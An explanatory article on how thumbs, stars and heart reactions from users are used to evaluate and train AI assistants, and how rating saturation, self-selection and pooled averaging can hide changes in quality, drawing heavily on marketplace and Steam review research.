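# Saturation and averaging in user ratings used to train and evaluate AI assistants

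## How user ratings are collected and used

A user rating is a person's judgement of an answer from, or a conversation with, an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI. Users usually give ratings by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing a number of stars or attaching an emoji. Companies average these ratings to compare versions of an assistant and decide which to release. They also train later versions to produce the kind of answer users rated well. Microsoft recommends both uses in its design guidance for AI products.

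Each use relies on the assumption that a higher average means a better assistant for the people who use it. That assumption can fail in at least two ways. Ratings can cluster so heavily at one value that real improvements barely change the average, and the overall average can rise while some users get worse answers. How serious these problems are depends on who gives the ratings, in what form, and how the company uses them.

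### Users and paid annotators

Many of the human judgements that shape assistants come from paid annotators. A well-known early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who ranked alternative answers to the same request. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had mostly learned the preferences of the contractors and of OpenAI's own researchers, and they did not claim that it reflected those of any broader group.

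Annotators follow written instructions, work through requests the company has picked, and are paid for each judgement. The company can check their work and discard the bad parts. Ordinary users rate answers to their own questions when they feel like it, and nobody tells them what a thumbs-up should mean. They usually don't rate at all. The response rate, the share of interactions that receive a rating, can be tiny for a single type of reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding a message.

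Cost is one reason companies want user ratings. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that getting the most out of human annotation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that user ratings are free and arrive continuously. A company that pleases its users also tends to keep them. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who work from a rulebook may not share the priorities of the people who use the product.

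Another team at Meta relied more on annotators. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they kept annotators' preferences as the main signal and used user signals as a supplement. The two positions can be reconciled. Users know best whether an answer served their purpose, but they often can't judge well whether it was correct, since a person who could check the answer might not have needed to ask.

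### Absolute ratings and comparisons

An absolute rating, such as a thumb, a star score or an emoji, applies to one answer on its own. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. According to Lambert, developers usually train on comparisons and keep absolute ratings as supplementary information. Annotators can often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but some developers reduce this to a winner and a loser before training.

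Users sometimes make comparisons too, as when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks them to choose one. This requires generating a second answer and interrupting someone who wanted only one. Williams and colleagues note that the feedback providers get for free is mostly thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The format matters because two good answers can both earn a thumbs-up, whereas a comparison at least prompts the rater to look for a difference between them.

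Reactions such as Meta's heart have no negative counterpart, so their positive rate is calculated differently. The rate for thumbs is the share of ratings that are positive, while the rate for hearts is the share of all answers that receive a heart, so answers with no reaction lower it. The same assistant could have positive rates of 98% by thumbs and 0.1% by hearts, both correct.

Companies also infer feedback from users' behaviour, which Microsoft calls implicit feedback. Nie and colleagues recorded whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of an answer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor turns users' responses into training signals and ships a new version of its model as often as every five hours. One measure Cursor tracks is whether the model's edits remain in the user's code. These signals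 are not ratings in the strict sense, but companies often read them alongside thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### From a thumbs-up to a release decision

When a user rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company usually collects the whole conversation along with the rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and may then analyse it or train models on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may also train on the whole conversation after either rating, even if the user has otherwise opted out.

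To evaluate an assistant, the company records each thumbs-up as 1 and each thumbs-down as 0, then takes the mean. A mean taken over all ratings, regardless of user or topic, is a pooled average.

To compare two versions of an assistant, the company runs an A/B test. It assigns users at random to the current version or the candidate and compares the averages after some days. Because the two groups differ only by chance, a large enough gap in the averages is evidence that the model caused it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) places this step near the end of the release process. Once a candidate has done well enough on internal evaluations and safety checks, the company gives it to a small number of users and looks at aggregate data on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version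 10% of traffic for a week, although they chose between versions based on engagement rather than ratings.

When ratings are rare, comparing two versions can require a large sample. Han and colleagues computed their reaction rate as a plain mean over a million prompts per version. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts. The standard error of the difference between two versions is then about 4.5% of the base rate, so the true rate has to change by roughly 9% to be distinguishable from noise at the usual 95% level. The required change is probably larger, because this calculation treats every prompt as independent, while one person may send dozens of them and have a fixed habit of giving hearts or never giving any.

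### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on human judgements so that it can score answers no human has rated. The assistant being trained, called the policy, then answers many requests, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point, because optimizing for the score alone can damage other qualities, such as grammar.

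The thumbs-up on the cover letter enters this process as a label. The reward model reads the conversation and the answer and outputs a probability *p* that the user will react positively. The label *s* is 1 if the user did and 0 if not. Training then minimises the binary cross-entropy loss, which both Meta teams used for their models of user reactions:

loss = −[*s* · ln *p* + (1 − *s*) · ln(1 − *p*)]

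When the model predicts *p* = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the user gives a thumbs-up and 2.30 if not. A confident wrong prediction therefore adds far more to the loss than a confident correct one. Over many examples, training to reduce the loss moves *p* towards the frequency with which users react positively to such answers. The model first computes an unbounded number *u*, the log-odds of a positive reaction. The logistic function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) then converts *u* to *p*, which lies between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 and a *u* of about 2.2.

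Companies use 0 to record different things. Where users can give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, 0 can mean a thumbs-down. In Meta's reaction models, it means that the user did not give the reaction, which groups answers people disliked with answers they liked well enough but did not react to.

Comparisons need a different formula. Developers usually take the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each answer a score *r*:

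P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

With scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no zero point, which means it ranks the answers to a request but doesn't show whether any of them is good.

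Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't fit this formula directly, because each applies to a single answer, with no other answer to the same request to compare it with. One solution is the cross-entropy reward model above. Another is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, named after the two psychologists whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired it. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the policy without a separate reward model, making answers with a positive label more likely and answers with a negative label less likely than they were under a frozen reference model. The adjustment shrinks for answers whose probability has already moved a long way, which limits the effect of any single label.

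Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization, a leading method that learns from pairs of answers, on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. KTO still performed comparably after they discarded up to 90% of the positive examples. This is good evidence that yes-or-no labels can be enough to train on, but weaker evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the labels in these experiments came from existing preference datasets, with the preferred answer relabelled as good and the other as bad.

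A thumbs-up is rarely the only signal. OpenAI trains on a weighted mixture of signals, including correctness, safety and adherence to its published rules for model behaviour. It added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that mixture for an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, which it withdrew within days. Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-ups more cautiously, to help choose training examples by rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes several answers to each request, a reward model scores them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is above a threshold. Nie and colleagues regard using such signals in reinforcement learning itself as an open problem.

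A reward model can also help a company decide whether to release a new version of an assistant. Han and colleagues used theirs to predict the chance of a heart for answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and averaged the predictions for each of ten versions. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in reaction rate that those versions produced in live tests. The team concluded that Meta could block a bad version before any user saw it, provided it also checked helpfulness, factuality and safety. But none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the result does not show whether the predictions stay reliable once a policy is optimised against them, as Meta went on to do. If a company uses ratings both to train an assistant and to evaluate it, a distortion in the ratings can go unnoticed at both steps.

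### Saturation and averaging

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 98 of 100 answers from the old model and 98 of 100 from the new one. The new model may have turned fifty adequate answers into excellent ones, or it may have introduced errors that nobody noticed. The score is the same either way, because users who were already satisfied can't give a higher rating than a thumbs-up. Even a flawless model could gain only two points. Such ratings are saturated, and saturation at the top of a scale is called a ceiling effect. Meta's hearts, which users give to only 1 in 1,000 answers, show the opposite, a floor effect. Saturation of a capability benchmark is a separate problem, in which models answer nearly every question correctly and the test needs harder questions.

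Averaging can mislead even when ratings are not saturated. Suppose 1,000 users give one rating each, and 900 of them write in English and 100 in Swahili. With the old model, 80% of each group give a thumbs-up. With the new one, the share rises to 85% among English speakers and falls to 60% among Swahili speakers. The pooled average still rises from 80% to 82.5%, because 765 English speakers and 60 Swahili speakers give a thumbs-up. Each language group is a segment, meaning a set of users or conversations with a trait in common. Unless the company breaks its ratings down by language, it sees a 2.5-point improvement and releases a model that doubles the thumbs-down rate among Swahili speakers from 20% to 40%.

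## Why ratings crowd at one end of the scale

The median eBay seller has 100% positive ratings and the mean is 99.3%, according to *Two is better than one* (Shan, Sun and Wang, 2026), so 98% would be a poor score. Online marketplaces have disclosed far more about their ratings than AI companies have, so most of the evidence on why ratings crowd together concerns sellers, hosts and freelancers. Only some of it applies to AI assistants, because several of the pressures on raters depend on there being a person who stands to lose from a bad score.

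### Marketplace ratings

Shan and colleagues also report that 74% of guest reviews on Airbnb give five stars. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) cites a share of nearly 90% for UberX trips in Chicago in early 2017. The paper's own data come from a large site where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. Between January 2014 and May 2016, 83% of the ratings there fell between 4.75 and 5 stars, and 0.9% were one star.

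Other distributions are less lopsided. *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) reports that Amazon's ratings have a large peak at five stars and a small one at one star, a pattern researchers call J-shaped. In the paper's Yelp sample, the average rating was 3.79 and most restaurants with more than 200 ratings scored between 3.5 and 4.5, so a five-star scale can leave some room for higher scores.

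The freelance site's average rating rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with exactly five stars went from 33% to 85%. Stoikov and colleagues identify the site as oDesk and, citing earlier accounts of the same research, put the rise at one star over seven years. Filippas and colleagues also found rising averages at four other marketplaces, including a home-sharing site and a rival site for freelancers. The crowding at the top developed while these sites were running, so it is possible to look for what pushed the ratings up.

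### Sparing the person behind the rating

The freelance site accidentally tested how candid its raters were. In 2013 it began also asking employers whether they would hire the same worker again, and promised that neither the worker nor other employers would see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% still gave four or more stars in public. Employers who were happy in private almost never gave a bad public rating.

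Employers may have given high public scores because they feared an angry worker or because they were kind. After ten months the site started showing the private scores to other employers, but only as averages over batches, so a worker could rarely tell who had given which score. The private scores began rising immediately, while the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. Fear of retaliation alone should have changed the scores little, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to damage a worker's prospects. Kindness may not be the whole explanation, since workers now had a reason to ask for good private scores as well. In an earlier version of the paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) mention a survey in which 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

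Reciprocity pushes ratings up only where buyers and sellers rate each other. A buyer may give a good rating in the hope of getting one back, or withhold a bad one for fear of retaliation. Many sites therefore reveal both ratings at the same time. When Airbnb did this, the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2%, so reciprocity explains little of the crowding there. It seems to have mattered more on eBay, where ratings became more informative after the company stopped sellers from answering a bad rating with one of their own.

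Kindness can explain why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising year after year. Filippas and colleagues propose that each rise in the average leads to another. When the average is 3.7 stars, a rating of four does a worker no harm. Once most workers have five stars, a four makes a worker look risky, so an employer who wants to spare the worker has to give five, which raises the average again. Drivers for ride-hailing apps knew that a four could hurt them. One Lyft driver posted a guide in his car telling passengers that four stars meant "This driver sucks, fire him slowly", according to Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars*.

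The economists trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later reviews to separate falling standards from better work. The text became more favourable, but the stars rose much faster, and the gap between actual and predicted ratings accounts for more than half of the increase over six years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If written praise has inflated as well, falling standards account for a larger share of the increase.

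Little of this applies to an AI assistant. It doesn't rate its users, so reciprocity plays no part. It has no income to lose, and a thumbs-down goes to the company rather than onto a public profile, so nothing drives the spiral. Politeness could still affect ratings. Since the 1990s, researchers have argued that people unconsciously apply social norms to computers, and *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) bases its study of a Google coding assistant on that idea. In the messages that 372 developers wrote to the assistant, about 7% of turns carried negative sentiment and 1% positive, which suggests that professional users don't hold back much. Users who treat an assistant as a friend or partner may be gentler, but no published study appears to have tested whether they avoid giving it bad ratings.

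Standards for AI assistants could also drift in the opposite direction. Users who get used to a better model may stop giving a thumbs-up to answers that would have impressed them a year earlier. That would hold down the positive rate while the assistant improves, which would be as misleading as inflation.

### Silence, vague questions and departures

The remaining causes apply even when no person is being rated. The main one is self-selection, and Stoikov and colleagues describe two forms of it. People with middling experiences seldom write reviews, which leaves few ratings in the middle of the scale. People also mostly buy what they expect to like, which adds ratings at the top. On Yelp, users with fewer than five ratings gave mostly five stars, with a second large peak at one. Among users with more ratings, the peak was at four stars and the distribution was smoother.

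To test for selection in who leaves reviews, Airbnb offered a randomly chosen group of guests a coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews tended to be more negative than those in the control group (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021, *More Reviews May Not Help*), which suggests that disappointed guests had been keeping quiet. The same seems to happen on eBay, where dividing a seller's positive ratings by all sales, instead of by all ratings, gives a better indication of quality.

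Yet customers who stay silent are sometimes happier than those who leave ratings. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that at four large retailers, ratings prompted by email were up to half a star higher than unprompted ones. A review prompt on the games store Steam also raised the share of positive reviews. Selection can therefore raise or lower an average, and the direction has to be measured for each product. No AI company appears to have published an experiment like Airbnb's, so it isn't known whether users who never use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are more satisfied than those who do.

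Making ratings compulsory would not fully prevent crowding. On the music app Piki, listeners had to rate each clip before they could hear the next, and some still liked every song. In *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023) found that a listener's other ratings had more than twice the weight of other listeners' ratings of the same song in predicting a single rating (standardised coefficients of 0.28 and 0.11). The gap may be smaller for factual answers, because people would agree more about which answers are good than about which songs are. But there are generous and strict raters everywhere, and a score can change simply because the mix of them has changed.

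Vague questions also cause crowding, and this applies fully to assistants. Shan and colleagues describe a yes-or-no rating by a function β(θ), the probability that a user responds positively to an item of quality θ, where θ runs from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best. The shape of β depends on how the question is worded. Users will say yes to "Did you have a positive experience?" for almost anything decent, but if asked whether it was the best experience they have ever had, they will say yes only for items near the top. A thumbs-up button usually has no wording. If users take it to mean "good enough" and withhold it only from the worst 5% of answers, the positive rate is 95%, and the ratings don't distinguish among the answers that got a thumbs-up. In a marketplace trial, more demanding verbal labels reduced rating inflation, which suggests that the question is part of the problem.

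Finally, dissatisfied users leave and stop giving ratings. Suppose 1,000 users each give one rating. The assistant serves 800 of them well, and they give a thumbs-up 95% of the time. It serves the other 200 poorly, and they give a thumbs-up half the time. The positive rate is 86%. If half of the poorly served users leave, the rate among those who stay is 90%, even though the answers haven't improved.

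There is limited evidence that dissatisfied users go on to use assistants less. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), an observational study at Apple, found that people delayed or reduced their use after unhelpful responses. Nam and colleagues found that Google developers whose messages had been more negative over four weeks were less likely to use the coding assistant in the following four, but the correlation was only 0.15, and the researchers do not claim that frustration caused developers to leave. Leaving a single conversation is harder to interpret, because satisfied users leave too. In a sample of 2,000 complaints from *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark drawn from the logs of a mainstream Chinese assistant, over 83% of the conversations ended straight after a poor attempt to fix the problem. But *The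 Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that only 1.25% of user messages gave positive feedback, and attributes the low figure to people ending the conversation once they have what they came for.

### Published figures for AI assistants

Few users give ratings. Google's developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in 2% of conversations. In the Chinese assistant's logs, Hong and colleagues counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions, or 0.16%. Those sessions also contained 199 written complaints, about three for each dislike. Users repeated a request in more than 10,000 cases, but that number overstates dissatisfaction because people also repeat themselves for reasons other than annoyance.

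Older systems got more feedback. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes a public challenge for voice chatbots in which somewhat fewer than half of the conversations ended with a score. Those scores did not correlate with the sentiment users expressed during the conversation. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot from Meta, gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

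Surveys suggest that users rate more often than logs show. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, and 115 said they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down most times or every time they used it. They may have meant one rating per visit, and people who answer surveys are probably more eager than most to give feedback. Another 27 said they did not rate because they did not know they could.

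Published positive rates are even scarcer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) has the best series, drawn from 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive, and the monthly rate ranged from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July and October 2025. These ratings clearly lean towards the top, but they are far enough below eBay's 99% to leave room for an improvement to show. In ordinary conversations with BlenderBot 3, users liked 2.6% of its messages and disliked 2.2%, a positive rate of about 54%. Thumbs ratings of AI answers evidently don't have to saturate, and the weaker chatbot got worse ratings, as one would hope.

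| Product | Response rate | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant, 2025 | 0.6% of turns | not published |
| Claude, 2024–2025 | not published | 79.8% of thumbs |
| BlenderBot 3, 2023 | 4.8% of messages | about 54% of thumbs |

Claude's ratings rose from 2.7 thumbs-up per thumbs-down to 5.1. Better models are an obvious explanation, but the share of rated conversations about software development fell over the same period, and the people who choose to rate may also have changed. *Who's in Charge?* warns that raters are a self-selected group who may respond mainly to answers that were notably helpful or notably bad. The freelance site's public scores could be checked against its private ones, but no second measure has been published for Claude. One could instead use the economists' other method by training a model on early conversations to predict the rating from what the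 user wrote, then testing whether later users who write the same words are more likely to give a thumbs-up.

Thumbs ratings can still be informative despite selection bias. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sorted Microsoft Copilot conversations by the kind of work involved and found a correlation above 0.75 between the share of thumbs that were positive and the share of tasks that another AI model judged complete. The paper nevertheless based most of its analysis on a random sample of all conversations, because the selection bias in thumbs could be strong. The correlation shows that users and the model tended to agree on which kinds of work go well. It doesn't show that the positive rates are accurate, since both measures could be too high for every kind of work.

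When companies use an AI model to guess the reactions of users who left no rating, the guesses can create a ceiling effect that the users' real reactions would not show. Hong and colleagues had 26 models predict whether users had reacted well or badly to 2,000 answers, split evenly between the two. All 26 predicted good reactions too often. DeepSeek V3 identified 99.7% of the good reactions but only 11.6% of the bad ones, so its predictions would have put the positive rate at 94%, when the true rate was 50%. Predictions from Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the 26, would have put it at 64%. A model that the team trained on real user feedback came closest, at 55%.

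No major provider appears to have published the distribution of star ratings for a current general-purpose assistant, or the share of positive thumbs for ChatGPT or Gemini. For these products, the claim that ratings are saturated rests on an analogy with marketplaces. The analogy is weakest for the best-documented cases of inflation, in which people give high ratings to spare other people. Restaurants on Yelp may be a closer parallel than freelancers, because Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where the relationship is less personal.

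### Rare reactions and the floor

When few users respond, the sample of thumbs ratings shrinks, but the positive rate can still take any value. The score for Meta's hearts is the response rate itself, so a low response rate puts it near zero. Counting dislikes as a share of all sessions has the same effect, as in the Chinese assistant's 0.16%.

Statistically, a floor resembles a ceiling. If *n* independent observations have a positive rate *p*, the log-odds can be estimated with a standard error of about

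1 / √(*n* · *p* · (1 − *p*))

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards either end, to about 0.02 at 98% and 0.001 at 0.1%. To match the precision of 1,000 thumbs ratings at a positive rate of 50%, a company would need nearly 13,000 ratings at 98%, or 250,000 answers if users gave hearts to 0.1% of them.

Answers are much easier to collect than thumbs, though. Near either end of the scale, precision depends on *n* · *p* · (1 − *p*), which is roughly the number of times the rarer outcome occurred. At a response rate of 0.6% and a positive rate of 98%, a million answers yield 6,000 thumbs, of which 120 point down. The same million answers would yield 1,000 hearts. The hearts give an estimate about three times as precise, even though they look much sparser.

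A missing heart, unlike a thumbs-down, does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong. If an adequate answer becomes a wrong one, the share of answers that get a heart usually stays the same, because the adequate answer would not have earned a heart either.

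## What a saturated score can still measure

A score of 98% is still informative, because the share of negative ratings can rise or fall from 2%. How useful the score is to a company depends on how much it moves when quality changes and how much it varies by chance. Both shrink as the score approaches 100%, but at different rates.

### Compression near the ceiling

Like the probability in a reward model, the positive rate *R* is the logistic function of its log-odds *x*. Differentiating that function gives

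d*R* = *R*(1 − *R*) d*x*

Suppose a new version of an assistant raises the log-odds by 0.2, which means 22% more thumbs-up for each thumbs-down. If the positive rate was 50%, it rises by 5 points. If it was 95%, it rises by about 0.95 points, and if it was 99%, by 0.2. (The exact figures at 95% and 99% are 0.87 and 0.18, because the curve goes on flattening along the way.)

When Claude's monthly positive rate rose from 72.8% to 83.7%, the odds of a thumbs-up nearly doubled. The same change in odds would have raised a product's positive rate from 95% to 97.3%, or from 99% to 99.5%. On a chart that runs from 0 to 100, the half-point rise from 99% would be much harder to see than Claude's rise of nearly 11 points.

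The noise shrinks as well, but only with the square root of *R*(1 − *R*). As *R* rises from 50% to 95%, the movement becomes 5.3 times smaller and the noise 2.3 times smaller. By the formula for the standard error of the log-odds given earlier, detecting the shift therefore takes 5.3 times as many ratings at 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%. Someone who ignored the drop in noise would square the loss of movement, get 28 and 640 times as many instead, and might wrongly give up on the ratings.

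| Positive rate | Effect of a 0.2 rise in log-odds | Standard error with 10,000 ratings | Ratings needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 0.50 points | 1,600 |
| 95% | 0.95 points | 0.22 points | 8,300 |
| 99% | 0.20 points | 0.10 points | 40,000 |

The last column is for an A/B test with an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting 40,000 ratings per version is inconvenient but feasible for a product with a hundred million users. It may not be feasible for one language or one type of task within that product.

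These figures assume that an improvement shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever the product starts. Near the ceiling, such a shift removes about the same fraction of thumbs-down ratings. For example, a shift of 0.2 cuts them by 17% at a positive rate of 95% and by 18% at 99%. This seems a reasonable default, but the last few complaints may be the hardest to remove, and some thumbs-down ratings may be accidental. Suppose 1% of ratings are thumbs-down and half of those are accidental. Halving the number of dissatisfied users then raises the log-odds by 0.29, compared with about 0.7 if there were no accidental ratings.

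Rescaling can expand compressed differences that users reported, but it can't recover those they had no way to report, such as the difference between an adequate answer and an excellent one.

### What the ratings contain and what a dashboard shows

Companies often monitor ratings with fixed rules, such as an alarm that goes off when the positive rate drops by 3 points. If the rate is normally 80%, thumbs-down must rise from 20% to 23% of ratings to set off the alarm, an increase of 15%. If the rate is normally 97%, they must double from 3% to 6%. As the score rises, the alarm becomes less sensitive to proportional increases in thumbs-down, without anyone deciding that it should.

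The best evidence on this comes from game reviews on Steam, not ratings of assistants. Steam's players either recommend a game or don't, and in October 2019 Steam began asking them to review games they had recently played. Steam's owner, Valve, doesn't publish when the request appears, so Chen and colleagues inferred it from 21.6 million reviews of 315 popular games, which record how long each reviewer had played. Before the change, players posted almost the same number of reviews at 179 and 180 minutes of play, but afterward they posted 2,316 at 179 minutes and 11,163 at 180.

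That jump allowed a natural experiment. The researchers compared reviews written after three to four hours of play with those written after two to three hours, before and after the change. The two groups had played for similar amounts of time, so a difference that appeared only above three hours, and only after October 2019, probably came from the request. After the change, reviews written in the half hour after the three-hour mark outnumbered those written in the half hour before it by 4.25 to 1. About 96% of the extra reviews were positive, compared with 86% of those just below the mark.

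As a benchmark, the team used reviews from the first two hours of play, which come before the request. They measured pass-through, the share of a month's movement in those early reviews that also showed up among later reviewers. Pass-through fell from 0.73 to 0.18 just above three hours and from 0.81 to 0.64 just below. Compression accounts for roughly half of the loss above three hours. On the log-odds scale, which removes compression, pass-through still fell from 0.85 to 0.57 above three hours but hardly changed below. The remaining loss arose because the extra reviewers reacted only about half as strongly as volunteers when a game's early reviews got worse.

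Steam also gives games labels such as "Very Positive", which change at fixed percentages. The researchers applied the same boundaries to their two groups and looked at downturns, months when early reviews fell at least 10 points below their recent level. In the group above three hours, the label dropped in 42% of downturns before the change and 12% after it. In the group below three hours, it dropped in 47% before and 41% after. There were only 72 downturns before the change and 32 after, and the 95% interval for the difference between the groups just includes zero, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

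The reviews themselves lost much less information. Chen and colleagues measured how closely each group's log-odds followed the early reviews from month to month. The correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.22 above three hours and from 0.40 to 0.30 below, so the request accounted for a loss of about 0.03, with an interval from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.06. When they drew only 20 reviews from each group per month, the loss was 0.09. Each review had become less informative, but the increase in the number of reviews almost made up for it.

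The paper describes this using signal detection theory, which separates a detector's sensitivity (how well its evidence distinguishes a real change from noise) from its criterion (how much evidence it needs before it responds). The request mainly raised the criterion. In principle, a new threshold can lower it again. Among reviews from just above three hours, a threshold set for the new scale caught 25% of downturns, about twice as many as the label did, with the same rate of false alarms. But when the team reconstructed the score shoppers saw, no alternative rule beat the label at its low rate of false alarms, so catching more downturns meant accepting more false alarms. Old rules of thumb also stopped working. A five-point fall had flagged 34% of downturns before the change, but only 5% afterwards.

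The score over all reviews still fell around failures that developers had publicly acknowledged, such as outages or lost progress. It fell by 2.9 points after the change, compared with 1.0 before it. With only 25 such failures after the change, the larger drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the score had become less sensitive to them. These failures produced complaints, and the request had added far fewer complaints than praise. Oddly, the score from early reviews did not fall at all. A "downturn" in this study therefore means that newcomers liked a game less, not necessarily that the game got worse.

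Chen and colleagues suggest that feedback buttons on AI assistants may behave the same way, but they have no evidence from assistants. Their reviews are public verdicts on a purchase, whereas a thumbs-up is a private reaction to one answer. The source of the saturation is a more important difference. Steam's scores rose because a request for reviews brought in many contented players, and their numbers made up for how little each review revealed. If an assistant's positive rate rises from 80% to 97% while the number of ratings stays the same, nothing makes up for that loss, and detecting a given shift in log-odds takes more than five times as many ratings. The closest parallel to Steam would be a company that began asking for a rating after every long conversation.

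### Estimating quality above five stars

Stars offer more categories than thumbs, but averaging them is a problem because they are ordinal: their order is known, but the distances between them are not. Going from three stars to four may take a small improvement, and going from four to five a large one. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would record the same information as 1 to 5. But they would produce different averages, and sometimes a different winner.

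Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, recommend the ordered probit model instead. It assumes that each user has an unobserved, continuous opinion, that these opinions follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a set of cutpoints τ divides the curve into stars:

P(at most *k* stars) = Φ((τ_*k* − μ) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose 2% of ratings have one star, 2% two, 6% three, 20% four and 70% five. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the cutpoints must be −2.05, −1.75, −1.28 and −0.52 to reproduce those shares. If a new version raises μ by 0.2, the model predicts that five-star ratings will rise to 77% and that ratings of three stars or fewer will fall from 10% to 7%. The model predicts a share for every category, so the company can check it against the new ratings. With thumbs ratings, there is only one share to predict,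 so the model always fits and adds no information beyond the positive rate.

Average stars and the ordered probit model can rank products in opposite orders. Suppose the cutpoints are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and opinions of version A of an assistant have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while those of version B have a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 2. A averages 4.72 stars and B only 4.32, because B's worst answers pull its average down while its best ones can't get more than five stars. This happens with real ratings too. *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) compares 30 films and finds one pair that the two methods rank in opposite orders. The ordered probit model also matched the distributions of stars much better.

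Averages are still the common choice. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* surveyed psychology articles and found that all those analysing ordinal data treated the distances between adjacent values as equal. Syiem and Velloso found the same assumption in 319 of 527 statistical tests in papers sampled from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction.

But a company might reasonably prefer version A, because only 0.5% of its ratings have three stars or fewer, compared with about 20% of B's. B scores higher only because the model assumes that opinions vary as widely above five stars, where users can't report differences, as they do below. Under that assumption, more one-star ratings can raise the estimate of mean opinion. If one-star ratings triple from 2% to 6% while five-star ratings stay at 70% and the cutpoints stay the same, the estimate from a model fitted to those two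 shares rises from 5.5 to 6.0.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, make the general version of this objection. Surveys ask people whether they are very, pretty or not too happy, and economists use the answers to compare the average happiness of groups. Bond and Lang show that an ordered probit can't establish which group is happier on average unless the two variances are exactly equal. If they differ, replacing the bell curve with a suitably skewed one reverses the order while fitting the answers just as well. Researchers disagree about how plausible such skewed curves are. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) suggests comparing medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change their order. This is of little use for saturated ratings, because when more than half the users of each version give five stars, both medians lie above the top cutpoint and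 the ratings alone can't show which is higher.

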